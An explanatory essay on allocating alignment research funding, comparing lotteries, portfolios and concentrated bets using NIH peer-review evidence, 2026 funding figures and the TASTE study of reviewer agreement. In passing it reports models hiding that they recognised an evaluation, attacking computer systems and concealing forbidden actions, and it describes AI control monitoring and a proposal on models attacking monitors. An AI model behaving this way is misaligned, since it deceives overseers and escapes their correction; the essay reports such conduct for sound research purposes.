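# Funding alignment research when no one can tell which approaches will pay off: lotteries, portfolios and concentrated bets

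## The choice facing alignment funders

Alignment research aims to make AI systems, including systems more capable than today's, reliably do what people intend. Foundations, private donors, governments and AI companies fund it. Experts cannot reliably judge in advance which approaches will work, but funders still have to decide how to divide their budgets. Funders can draw lots among proposals that look good enough, spread their money over many approaches, or put large sums into a few. Medical research agencies, national science funders and venture capital firms have faced versions of the same problem, and their experience provides some evidence for alignment funders to use.

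### What alignment researchers do

Alignment research starts from a worry about AI systems that pursue goals of their own. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical research, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) urged people to prepare now for such "misaligned" systems. It wanted safety techniques for AI agents of roughly human ability. It also wanted techniques that could scale to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and a method that serves one of these purposes can be useless for the other.

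Much depends on what researchers assume about future AI, as five approaches show:

- Some researchers train models to behave well. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes the company's work on methods, environments and datasets for making its model Claude helpful, harmless and honest. People who rely on training assume that good behaviour in situations they can check will carry over to situations they cannot.
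- Researchers in AI control suppose that training may have failed and that the model may be working against its users. They design monitoring and restrictions to limit the damage, and assume that the model is not yet capable enough to defeat them.
- Others run stress tests, in which they provoke or deliberately build bad behaviour in today's models to study it. They assume that today's failures resemble later ones.
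- Interpretability researchers examine what happens inside a model as it computes, on the assumption that people can come to understand it.
- Theorists look for principles that would hold for systems unlike today's. The research areas listed by Open Philanthropy (2025) included theoretical work on what training tends to produce and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence". Anyone who funds this work assumes that there is time for it to mature.

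These assumptions do not fit together well. If AI far beyond human ability arrives in two years, the controls may not hold and the theory may come too late. If progress is slow, the theory could arrive in time, but some of the tools built for today's models will be obsolete.

### Why payoffs are hard to foresee

The systems that matter most may not exist yet. A researcher can test a monitoring tool on current models, but a good result is only indirect evidence about their successors. Funders also do not know how long they have before transformative AI arrives. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking now expects it sooner than before, but calls these projections uncertain. One Coefficient team plans for it to arrive within a few years, while the others hedge across different dates.

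Alignment research also has no agreed measure of success. A vaccine trial can count infections. The obvious equivalent in alignment is to count how often a model misbehaves in tests, but a model may pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 that found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated and did not say so. A fall in bad behaviour during tests can therefore mean that a model is better aligned or that it is better at recognising tests.

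Researchers also disagree about what the problem is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the problems are hard but within range of its approaches, while someone who thinks they go well beyond that will see a grim outlook for everyone. Two reviewers who differ in this way could give the same proposal opposite scores, even if both read it correctly.

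### What became of one hope

Interpretability shows how long such uncertainty can last. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recounts that for decades the conventional wisdom was that nobody could see how AI models worked. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues proposed to reverse-engineer language models, as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes their hope that, if this were possible, it might explain current safety problems, reveal new ones and perhaps even anticipate those of powerful models not yet built.

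On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of priorities. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had aimed to fully understand a network's mechanisms by breaking the network into interpretable components and describing how they interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

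There were two reasons besides difficulty. Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time. Models had also become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves human overseers less to read.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that proved useful, a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's internal activity into text. It consists of two copies of a language model. One copy takes a snapshot of the internal activity, a long list of numbers, and writes a description of it. The other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to contain information about the original. Nothing in the training requires the description to be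 true, or even readable, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those without it. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on such tools, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lewis Smith and his co-authors announced a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving practical problems directly. Two leading teams had now stepped back from the same goal, which looks like a judgment against it.

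But in October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, argued that the outlook was far better than he had feared. Cammarata had shared the common view that networks mix unrelated concepts inside single neurons, but he now thinks researchers misread the evidence. He attributes this mixing in one much-studied early image model mostly to flaws in its design. After ordinary improvements to that design, he found 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He calls this a working hypothesis. testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques apply to models whose designs are secret.

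A donor who paid for full reverse-engineering in 2021 would thus have received a monitoring aid five years later. The aid has value, but it is not what the original plan offered. A reviewer who scored that plan low for feasibility and one who scored it high for usefulness could both now say they were right.

### How much money there is, and who has time to give it away

Manifund, a platform where people post proposals for public funding, tallies the philanthropic money in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The figures below are from the bulletin as of 1 November, and many are best guesses. They cover AI safety as a whole, which includes policy, security and training programmes as well as alignment research.

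| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 18 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 1 |
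| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | 8 |
| Total | about 570 | about 1,850 | 140 |

The totals count some dollars twice because some of these funders give to one another. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the least certain of the large ones, since by November the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants. Even so, giving seems to have roughly tripled in a year. Coefficient, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, so its choices largely determine how the field's philanthropic money is divided. By its own count, Coefficient committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

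Much more money may follow. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which Pollard (2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*) values at $112 billion at the listing price. In the most widely quoted forecast, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. If the owners pay out 10% a year, new giving would come to $37 billion annually.

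That forecast covers every cause from malaria to animal welfare, and nobody knows what share alignment will get. A 5% share would equal the table's total for 2026. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Ben Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that "we have basically no idea" how much will reach his organisation. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The money also depends on the share prices of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people who know the field how likely those companies were to lose some 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One relayed an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher, if anything.

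For now, the larger funders are limited by staff time rather than money. Coefficient calls staff time "the main thing preventing us from scaling our impact". Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that 30 to 60 people worldwide did this work. Divided among them, the 2026 total comes to between $31 million and $62 million each. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to deploy because there are too few people to direct it. Coefficient has already simplified its procedures to save time. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and a $10 million grant to start a mathematics institute took 12 days from the first conversation.

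Most of this testimony comes from grantmakers who want more colleagues, and 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. The testimony is also hard to reconcile with Manifund's observation that Coefficient's careers page listed no open roles in mid-October. Good projects may be scarce as well. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at the foundation under its old name, agreed that a staff shortage had limited its technical grants, but added that a search for missed opportunities had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. Still, $1.85 billion divided among 140 staff, including support staff, is about $13 million per person, so funders have to judge any method of giving partly by how much staff attention it requires.

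### Three options, two decisions

A small fund housed at Manifund, grantmaking.ai, had $1 million to give in 2026 and received 581 applications. Reviewers screened out 143 and endorsed 91. The fund gave money to 33 projects, about $30,000 each on average. It had to decide both which projects to support and how large to make the grants. It could instead have given five projects $200,000 each.

A funder can choose projects by partial lottery, in which reviewers screen the proposals and some of those that remain enter a random draw. The fund could have drawn 33 proposals at random from the 91 that its reviewers endorsed.

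Diversification and concentration describe how a funder divides its budget. A diversified portfolio spreads money across approaches that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. A funder can make many grants without achieving this. For example, thirty control projects that all rely on a weaker model to monitor a stronger one would all fail if the stronger model learned to deceive its monitor. A concentrated bet puts a large share of the budget into one organisation or approach. In 2026, Coefficient made such a bet by giving $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation, while a programme named the Alignment Project spread sixty grants across many approaches.

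Choosing whom to fund and deciding how much to give are separate decisions, so a funder can combine lotteries, portfolios and concentrated bets. It could commit half its budget to one organisation and allocate the rest by lottery. It could set aside equal sums for training, control, interpretability and theory, and hold a lottery within each. In principle, it could even use a lottery to pick the recipient of one very large grant from a shortlist.

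Whether funders should use a lottery depends on the validity of reviewers' scores, meaning how well they predict what the research later achieves. Scores are reliable if different reviewers give the same proposal similar scores, but high reliability does not guarantee validity, because reviewers can agree and all be wrong. If validity is low among the proposals that pass screening, choosing among them by lottery loses little and saves staff the work of ranking them.

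How much to give each recipient depends more on diminishing returns, the tendency of each extra dollar to achieve less than the one before. If a team's second $10 million would achieve much less than its first, the money is better spent on another team of similar promise. If the second $10 million buys the computing power that makes the first worth spending, a large grant is better. In either case, saving staff time is a reason to make large grants. Moving as much money as Coefficient's one grant to Resolution would take about 5,300 grants of the size that grantmaking.ai made.

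A lottery also needs a pool of proposals, and funders award much alignment money without one. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research and sometimes helps create the organisations it then funds. It would need to hold an open call before it could award that money by lottery.

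## NIH grant review: whether reviewers agree and whether their scores predict results

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Outside scientists score the proposals, and grant recipients acknowledge their grants in their papers. Researchers can therefore study how much reviewers agree and whether their scores predict results.

### How NIH scores a proposal

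Most of the evidence concerns the R01, NIH's main grant for a single research project. Each application goes to a panel of scientists in its field. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) sets out the usual procedure:

1. At least three members of the panel read the application and write critiques. Each gives it a preliminary score for its likely overall impact, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), and further scores on separate criteria.
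2. The panel discusses roughly the half of its applications with the best average preliminary scores.
3. After the discussion every member gives a final score, including those who did not write a critique, and NIH averages these scores.
4. NIH staff consider the scores and critiques alongside their institute's priorities, and propose which applications to fund.

The three assigned reviewers have more influence than the averaging suggests. *'Your comments are meaner than your score'* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) reports that they announce their final scores aloud, and that the other members are expected to score within that range or tell the panel that they are going outside it.

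NIH also gives many applications a percentile, which ranks them against others that the same panel reviewed. For years, NIH's institutes mostly funded applications in percentile order, starting with the lowest (best), until the money ran out. In November 2025, NIH told them to stop relying on percentile cutoffs because it thought they gave numerical scores too much weight.

### Forty-three reviewers and 25 applications

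NIH keeps its panel meetings confidential, so a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison staged its own with experienced NIH reviewers and real applications for cancer research. The team could find applicants only through NIH's public database, which lists funded projects, so all 25 applications were for projects that eventually won funding. Sixteen had succeeded at the first attempt. For the other nine, the team used the original version that NIH had turned down.

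Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, analysed the scores and critiques that 43 reviewers wrote before any discussion. Two scores for the same application were no closer together than two scores for different applications, as they should have been if reviewers could tell an excellent application from a good one. The estimated share of the variation in scores that came from differences between applications was zero. With only 83 ratings, this estimate was imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval ran up to 0.14.

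The reviewers were also inconsistent with one another in how they converted a number of weaknesses into a score, though each was consistent from one application to the next, Pier explained in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*. One reviewer might list four weaknesses and give a 2, while another lists four and gives a 5.

In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Adjusting scores for each reviewer's general harshness or leniency reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers scored particular applications, and no general adjustment can remove that.

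In the 2017 study, discussion led reviewers to agree within their panels, but the panels did not agree with one another. The 42 reviewers met in four separate panels that drew on the same pool of applications. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, it was 0.67 among members of the same panel and −0.05 between panels.

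These were mock NIH meetings, but most of the reviewers who answered a survey found them very similar or identical to real ones. A funder who watched only one panel would have seen the experts move toward agreement and might have taken this as a sign that they were right.

### How many reviewers it takes

In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) made a firmer estimate from a larger experiment, using scores from 412 scientists who each reviewed three of 48 proposals. About 26 scientists scored each proposal, compared with the usual three at NIH. The proposals covered 12 areas of science. NIH had funded half of them at the first attempt. The other half, as in the smaller experiment, were rejected first versions of proposals that it later funded.

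With so many scores for each proposal, the team could separate the variation into consistent differences between proposals, consistent differences between reviewers, and everything else. The last category was by far the largest, and the differences between proposals were very small. For overall impact, the score that matters most for funding, the average of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2. It would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5, which Forscher and his co-authors consider a reasonable minimum for choosing grants.

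The Spearman–Brown formula connects these figures. If one reviewer's score has reliability *r*, the average of *n* reviewers' scores has reliability

R = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Each score combines a judgment that reviewers share with an error of the reviewer's own. When a funder averages several scores, the errors partly cancel and the shared judgment remains. Putting in the result for three reviewers gives the reliability of one:

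0.2 = 3*r* / (1 + 2*r*), so *r* = 0.2 / 2.6 ≈ 0.08

About 8% of the variation in single scores therefore reflects the proposals, and the other 92% reflects the reviewers and chance. Before rounding, *r* is 0.077, and for 12 reviewers the formula gives

R = (12 × 0.077) / (1 + 11 × 0.077) ≈ 0.5

Each additional reviewer improves reliability by less than the one before. Going from three reviewers to six raises it from 0.2 to 0.33, and reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 36. NIH had more than 35,000 applications under review for a single funding round in September 2026, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). At 36 reviews per application, that round would need over 1.2 million reviews.

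Reviewers agreed more about the applicant than about the research. With three reviewers, scores for the investigator had a reliability of about 0.3, while scores for the significance of the project needed 17 to 21 reviewers to reach 0.5. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers judge investigators by counting their papers and past grants. That would lead reviewers to give similar scores, but the scores may still be a poor guide to whether the new project will succeed.

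### Why low reliability limits validity

Reviewers who disagree at random cannot all be right, which puts a ceiling on how well their scores can predict results.

Suppose the panel's average score is S = T + E. T is the average that a very large number of reviewers would give the proposal, and E is the error that comes from asking only a few of them. Reliability, R, is the share of the variation in S that comes from T. If the errors have nothing to do with how the research turns out, then

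correlation of S with results = √R × correlation of T with results

No correlation can exceed 1, so the correlation between scores and results cannot exceed √R. That maximum is about 0.28 for one reviewer, 0.45 (√0.2) for three, and 0.71 for twelve.

Squaring the correlation between scores and results gives the share of the variation in results that the scores explain. With three reviewers, this share is at most 20%, even if the field's shared judgment predicted results perfectly. If that judgment correlated with results at 0.5, which would be impressive for a forecast of research, the average score from three reviewers would correlate with results at 0.22 and explain about 5% of the variation.

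### Strong proposals are harder to tell apart

Both experiments used only applications from scientists who eventually won the grant, so the reviewers never saw the weakest proposals. This is a serious objection because reliability depends on how much the proposals differ as well as on how much the reviewers err. Suppose differences between proposals contribute 34 units of variation and reviewers' errors contribute 66. Reliability is then 34/100, or 0.34. If a funder removes the weaker proposals and the 34 units shrink to 4, reliability falls to 4/70, or about 0.06, even though the reviewers err no more than before. Statisticians call this range restriction.

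Measured agreement among NIH reviewers falls when weak applications are left out. In a random sample of 2,076 R01 applications from 2014–2016, covering the whole range of quality, a single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.34 and the average of three had 0.61. Among the best-scored two thirds, estimated reliability fell to zero. Part of that drop comes from the method, because the applications were selected using the same scores whose agreement was being measured. This leaves applications with similar average scores, which lowers the estimate. Still, the full sample shows that NIH reviewers agree to a useful degree when weak proposals are included.

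The table compares the estimates. Some of the figures for three reviewers, and all the ceilings, follow from the formulas above.

| Evidence | Applications compared | Reliability of one reviewer | Reliability of three | Ceiling on validity with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pier and colleagues (2018) | 25, all from eventual winners | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forscher and colleagues | 48, all from eventual winners | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
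| Hesselberg and colleagues | Applications to four Norwegian funders | 0.18–0.29 | 0.40–0.55 | 0.63–0.74 |
| NIH scores, 2014–2016 | 2,076, full range of quality | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

Range restriction may not explain all of the low agreement in Forscher's experiment. On a nine-point scale, NIH's panels had given the funded proposals an average score of 1.9 and the rejected versions 3.9. The new reviewers saw much less difference between the two groups. Some of the original gap was presumably due to luck, because a proposal that drew generous reviewers was more likely to be funded.

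A funder screening out poor proposals can take some confidence from the 0.61 figure, but a funder choosing among the proposals that remain is in a situation closer to the two experiments. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* found a similar pattern using a different scoring scale. Pairs of reviewers agreed about whether an application deserved funding in 81–82% of cases for the poorer applications, but in only 33–35% for the best ones.

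NIH asks reviewers to score each proposal on a scale meant for every possible application, which may lead them to concentrate on spotting the bad ones. Reviewers might separate the good from the very good more reliably if funders asked them to compare strong proposals directly with one another, but neither experiment tested this.

### When disagreement is useful

Reviewers may also disagree because they know different things. Suppose a proposal's success depends equally on its biology, its statistics and its usefulness to patients, and a panel always contains one expert on each. Each expert scores only their own part, with perfect accuracy. If the three qualities are unrelated, the experts' scores will be too, and the Spearman–Brown formula will give the panel a reliability of zero, even though the average of their scores would be a perfect measure of the proposal. The formula is valid only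 for interchangeable reviewers, so the ceiling on validity derived from it doesn't hold here either.

Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed about 15% more. This may be because experts notice problems over which informed people reasonably differ, but funders may also send specialists the most complicated applications.

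The four staged panels had similar expertise but did not reach similar verdicts. This counts against the idea that most of the disagreement between reviewers was useful. If reviewers had disagreed because each noticed different things that were true, each panel should have combined those observations and come to much the same verdict as the others. The evidence is not decisive, because the panels saw a narrow range of applications.

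Whatever its source, disagreement can make a funding decision depend on which reviewers were chosen. Averaging their scores also discards much of what a specialist knows. If one reviewer in three finds a fatal flaw that the others missed, the average score gets only slightly worse. A funder that believes its reviewers disagree for good reasons should read their critiques instead of relying on the mean.

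### Whether better scores predict better results

In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) examined 137,215 R01 grants that NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations those papers had received by 2013, and the patents that drew on the work. Citations are a rough measure of scientific value, and a better study would trace effects on people's health. Alignment research has no comparable record of results, so it is easier to test whether its reviewers agree than whether their scores predict results.

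Grants with better scores produced more papers and citations. Among grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year, a score about 10 percentile points worse went with 9% fewer papers and 20% fewer citations. Reviewers could get this result just by favouring famous scientists, who tend to be cited whatever they do, so Li and Agha compared applicants with similar publication records, degrees, past grants and institutions. A gap of 7% for papers and 15% for citations remained, so the reviewers seem to have learned something from the proposals themselves.

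The scores were most informative about exceptional work. A score 10 points worse was associated with 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1% and 14% fewer patents. Predicting exceptional work matters because the results were heavy-tailed. Grants led to a median of 116 citations but a mean of 291, because a few very successful grants raised the mean.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much less favourable conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because NIH by then seldom funded grants with worse scores. Within this group, percentile scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. Given two grants, the scores would identify the more productive one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only grants at the 2nd percentile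 or better clearly earned more citations than the rest. Of the grants at percentile zero, the best possible score, 17% had no citations.

### How both findings can hold

Li and Agha measured differences between averages, while Fang and his co-authors tested how well scores predict the results of individual grants. In the second analysis, each percentile point corresponded to about 9.6 citations, so a ten-point difference corresponded to 96, about a third of what the average grant received. But citations varied widely between grants, with a standard deviation of 574. A difference of 96 is therefore large for a funder with thousands of grants but very hard to detect when comparing two of them.

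The papers also covered different ranges of scores. Li and Agha included grants with much worse scores, some beyond the 40th percentile, and a wider range makes any relationship between scores and results easier to see. They found the steepest differences among the very best scores, which fits Fang's finding that the top two or three percentiles stood out.

The studies are harder to reconcile between the 3rd and 20th percentiles. Fang and his co-authors point out that neighbouring percentiles did not differ significantly in the number of papers, but this is a weak test that could easily miss a small but steady advantage. For citations, for example, with about 4,900 grants at each percentile, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 12 between neighbours, which is more than the 9.6 that the test would need to detect.

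Fang and his colleagues also suggest that part of the correlation between scores and citations is spurious. Scientists cite more papers than they used to, and funding lines have become stricter, so newer grants tend to have both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha avoided this problem by comparing grants from the same year. Fang's concern about budgets is harder to dismiss. Grants below the funding line often received reduced budgets, which could have made them less productive whatever their quality.

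A funder considering a lottery needs to know how much it would lose by ignoring the scores. Suppose NIH could pay for half of the applications in the top 20 percentiles. Funding the better-scored half would improve the average percentile by about five points over a random draw. At 9.6 citations a point, that is 48 more citations per grant, or roughly 16% of the average. Li and Agha's comparison within panels and years implies a gain of about 10%. So scores that explain only 1% of the variation can still be worth using, if the funder wants citations and the gain justifies the effort of ranking. Fang and his co-authors doubt that it does, and suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% and the agency could then choose among those by lottery or by its own priorities.

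NIH now has to make finer distinctions than either paper considered. DrugMonkey (2026), a biomedical scientist, reports in the post *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* that the share of successful applications fell from about 20% to about 13% in the 2025 financial year. Virtually every application at about the 9th percentile or better had previously won funding, but in 2025 this was true only at about the 4th or better. NIH has proposed to report broad categories instead of exact scores. Marcum (2026), in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, objects that one category, "Competitive", would run from the 26th to the 50th percentile, and that staff might then create their own undocumented rankings. The evidence supports NIH's view that small differences in score mean little, but it gives less support to hiding the scores, since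 they do contain some information about average results, especially at the top.

### The proposals that NIH rejected

Neither paper can show what the rejected proposals would have achieved if funded. Li and Agha left them out on purpose, because a grant pays for staff and equipment, so funded scientists might publish more than rejected ones even if NIH had chosen between them at random.

Records of funded grants can't show whether panels regularly reject brilliant but unusual ideas, which would be the most important kind of mistake. Li and Agha think this is unlikely, because better scores were associated with more high-impact work among the grants they could observe. But their inference assumes that the pattern continues below the funding line, where funded grants are few and unusual.

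About 1% of the grants in the sample had percentiles worse than 50, and NIH staff had presumably made exceptions to fund them. Among these, worse scores went with *more* citations, perhaps because the staff recognised good projects that the panels had missed. These grants do not show how a typical proposal with a poor score would have done, because someone had a reason to fund each one despite its score. This selection may also make the scores look less accurate than they are.

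NIH would have to fund some poorly scored proposals at random and follow the results to learn what it misses by rejecting them. A partial lottery does this only for proposals that pass the screening, so NIH still wouldn't learn how the rest would have done.

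## TASTE: how far alignment researchers agree about alignment proposals

Alignment funders have no equivalent of NIH's decades of scored and completed grants. The nearest counterpart to the NIH reviewer experiments is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), a small study in which ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals for alignment research. Baig, Joren and Benton wanted to test whether AI models can judge research ideas. Nobody knows which proposals are best, so they looked for pairs on which experienced people agree, to use as the correct answers.

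### How the researchers scored the proposals

An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote all the proposals. The team began with 93 project ideas that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for a four-month fellowship. The model worked out what questions might have motivated these projects, then wrote dozens of new proposals for each question. Several rounds of selection left three proposals, each 200 to 250 words long, for each of 45 questions. One would measure whether an AI system attacks its monitors more successfully when it can observe side effects of the monitoring, such as delays.

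The raters had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them worked on each question:

1. Each rater read the three proposals alone and gave each an overall score. A 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, and a 5 meant an idea worthy of a full-time alignment researcher. Raters also said whether their confidence on that question was weak, medium or strong.
2. The four raters split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements.
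3. Each rater revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues then checked how often a rater's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement.

### From 53% to 77%

| Judgments included | Agreement with the other pair | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 370 |
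| All, after discussion | 49% | 353 |
| Strongly confident, before discussion | 59% | 76 |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% | 65 |
| Strongly confident, after discussion, scores at least two points apart (same question) | 83% | 19 |
| Final benchmark, mostly pairs from different questions | 77% | 85 |

The first figure can be set beside the NIH results. If scores follow a bell curve and ties are ignored, two raters whose scores have reliability *r* will prefer the same proposal with probability

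agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

This gives 50% when *r* = 0 and 100% when *r* = 1. Agreement of 53% corresponds to a reliability of about 0.09, close to the 0.08 for a single NIH reviewer judging strong applications. The match is partly luck, since with only 370 comparisons the true reliability could be anywhere from zero to about 0.25.

Discussion did not bring the two pairs closer together overall. Agreement went from 53% to 49%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The separate NIH panels had not converged with one another either.

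Agreement was higher among strongly confident raters, at 59% before discussion and 68% after. These figures leave out every judgment the rater had doubts about, which is more than four fifths of all judgments. Discussion may have helped these raters, but the samples are so small that the rise could also be chance.

Baig and colleagues next removed close calls, keeping only pairs that one strongly confident rater had scored at least two points apart on the five-point scale. To get enough pairs, they also compared proposals written for different questions. Often no single person in the other groups had scored both proposals, so the researchers drew one score for each from the other raters and checked which was higher.

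That left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. The team capped appearances at ten per proposal, which cut the benchmark to 92 pairs. Agreement on these was 77%, excluding seven ties. The choice of which pairs to drop was arbitrary, and when the team dropped pairs at random instead, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%.

### Why 77% does not describe an ordinary funding round

Only 166 of the 9,045 possible pairs among the 135 proposals passed the filters for confidence and score gap. A funder cannot discard the other pairs. If it has money for 30 proposals out of 100, it has to choose between the ones ranked 28th and 33rd, even though their scores will usually be similar and every reviewer may be unsure. Nearly three quarters of all the scores in the study were 2s or 3s, so close calls were normal.

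The 77% also depends heavily on a few raters. One rater supplied 38 of the 92 answers in the key and another supplied 27, while four raters supplied none. Selecting for strong confidence favors confident raters as well as clear cases.

In other ways, proposals in a real funding round should be easier to judge than those in this study. Several stages of selection had already removed the model's weakest proposals, whereas an open call attracts some that are plainly bad. Among NIH applications of every quality, a single reviewer's reliability was 0.34, which would mean 61% agreement on pairs by the formula above. The study's proposals also had no human applicants, and NIH reviewers agreed more about applicants than about projects. So 53% may be too low for a whole pool of applications, though it is probably a fair estimate of agreement when choosing among good ones.

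A funder could use these results to decide which proposals to choose by lottery. When reviewers are confident and see a large difference between proposals, other researchers tend to agree with them, so the funder has reason to follow their judgment. Choosing at random among the remaining proposals would override little that reviewers agree on.

It could still lose something that one perceptive reviewer knew. The study measures only whether researchers agree, and it did not track whether any of the proposed research worked. It also leaves out much of the field. The original project ideas came from AI control, stress tests and the supervision of AI systems more capable than people, and none of the proposals was for long-term theory. The team also favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones, which it acknowledges made them less novel, and reviewers might agree even less about unusual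 ideas.

### What the raters disagreed about

The raters had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases one rater had misread the proposal, in 6% both found it confusing, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. More time and clearer writing could have prevented many of these disagreements.

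Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations or how future AI systems would behave. A further 21% came from raters weighting importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. More reading time or more reviewers would not settle these disagreements. An average of twelve scores may be more stable than an average of three, but it still combines scores from raters who disagree about what will happen.

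How a funder should respond to a disagreement between reviewers depends on its cause. If one reviewer expects a technique to work on more capable models and the other does not, the funder can put some money behind each view. If they disagree because one misread the proposal, the funder should ask that reviewer to reread it.

### Using AI models to screen applications

Funders with hundreds of applications and few staff have an obvious reason to let AI models do some of the reviewing. On the 92 pairs, the best model in the August study, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the answer key 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. The scores of all the other leading models were consistent with guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Baig and colleagues note were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, luck can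 move a score by about ten percentage points in either direction, so the test is a poor way to rank models. The results also give no sign that models with greater general ability are better at judging safety proposals.

The comparison gives the people a somewhat unfair advantage, because only they had discussed the proposals. Fable 5 improved with more time to reason, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest.

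Some of the models' mistakes would matter in a funding round. Reversing the order of two proposals shifted a model's estimate of which was better by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When the team hid the question, their accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs. A funder's call for proposals resembles those questions, so an AI reviewer might favour applicants who echo the call's wording.

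The evidence on rejecting bad applications, which might be easier than choosing between decent ones, is also discouraging. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 1,099 research plans from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and removed the results. They asked 12 AI models whether each plan could properly test its hypothesis, and compared the answers with the reviewers' ratings of the full papers. On average, the models approved 92% of the sound plans but also 74% of the unsound ones. When told to reject anything not clearly strong, they approved 20% of the unsound plans but only 36% of the sound ones.

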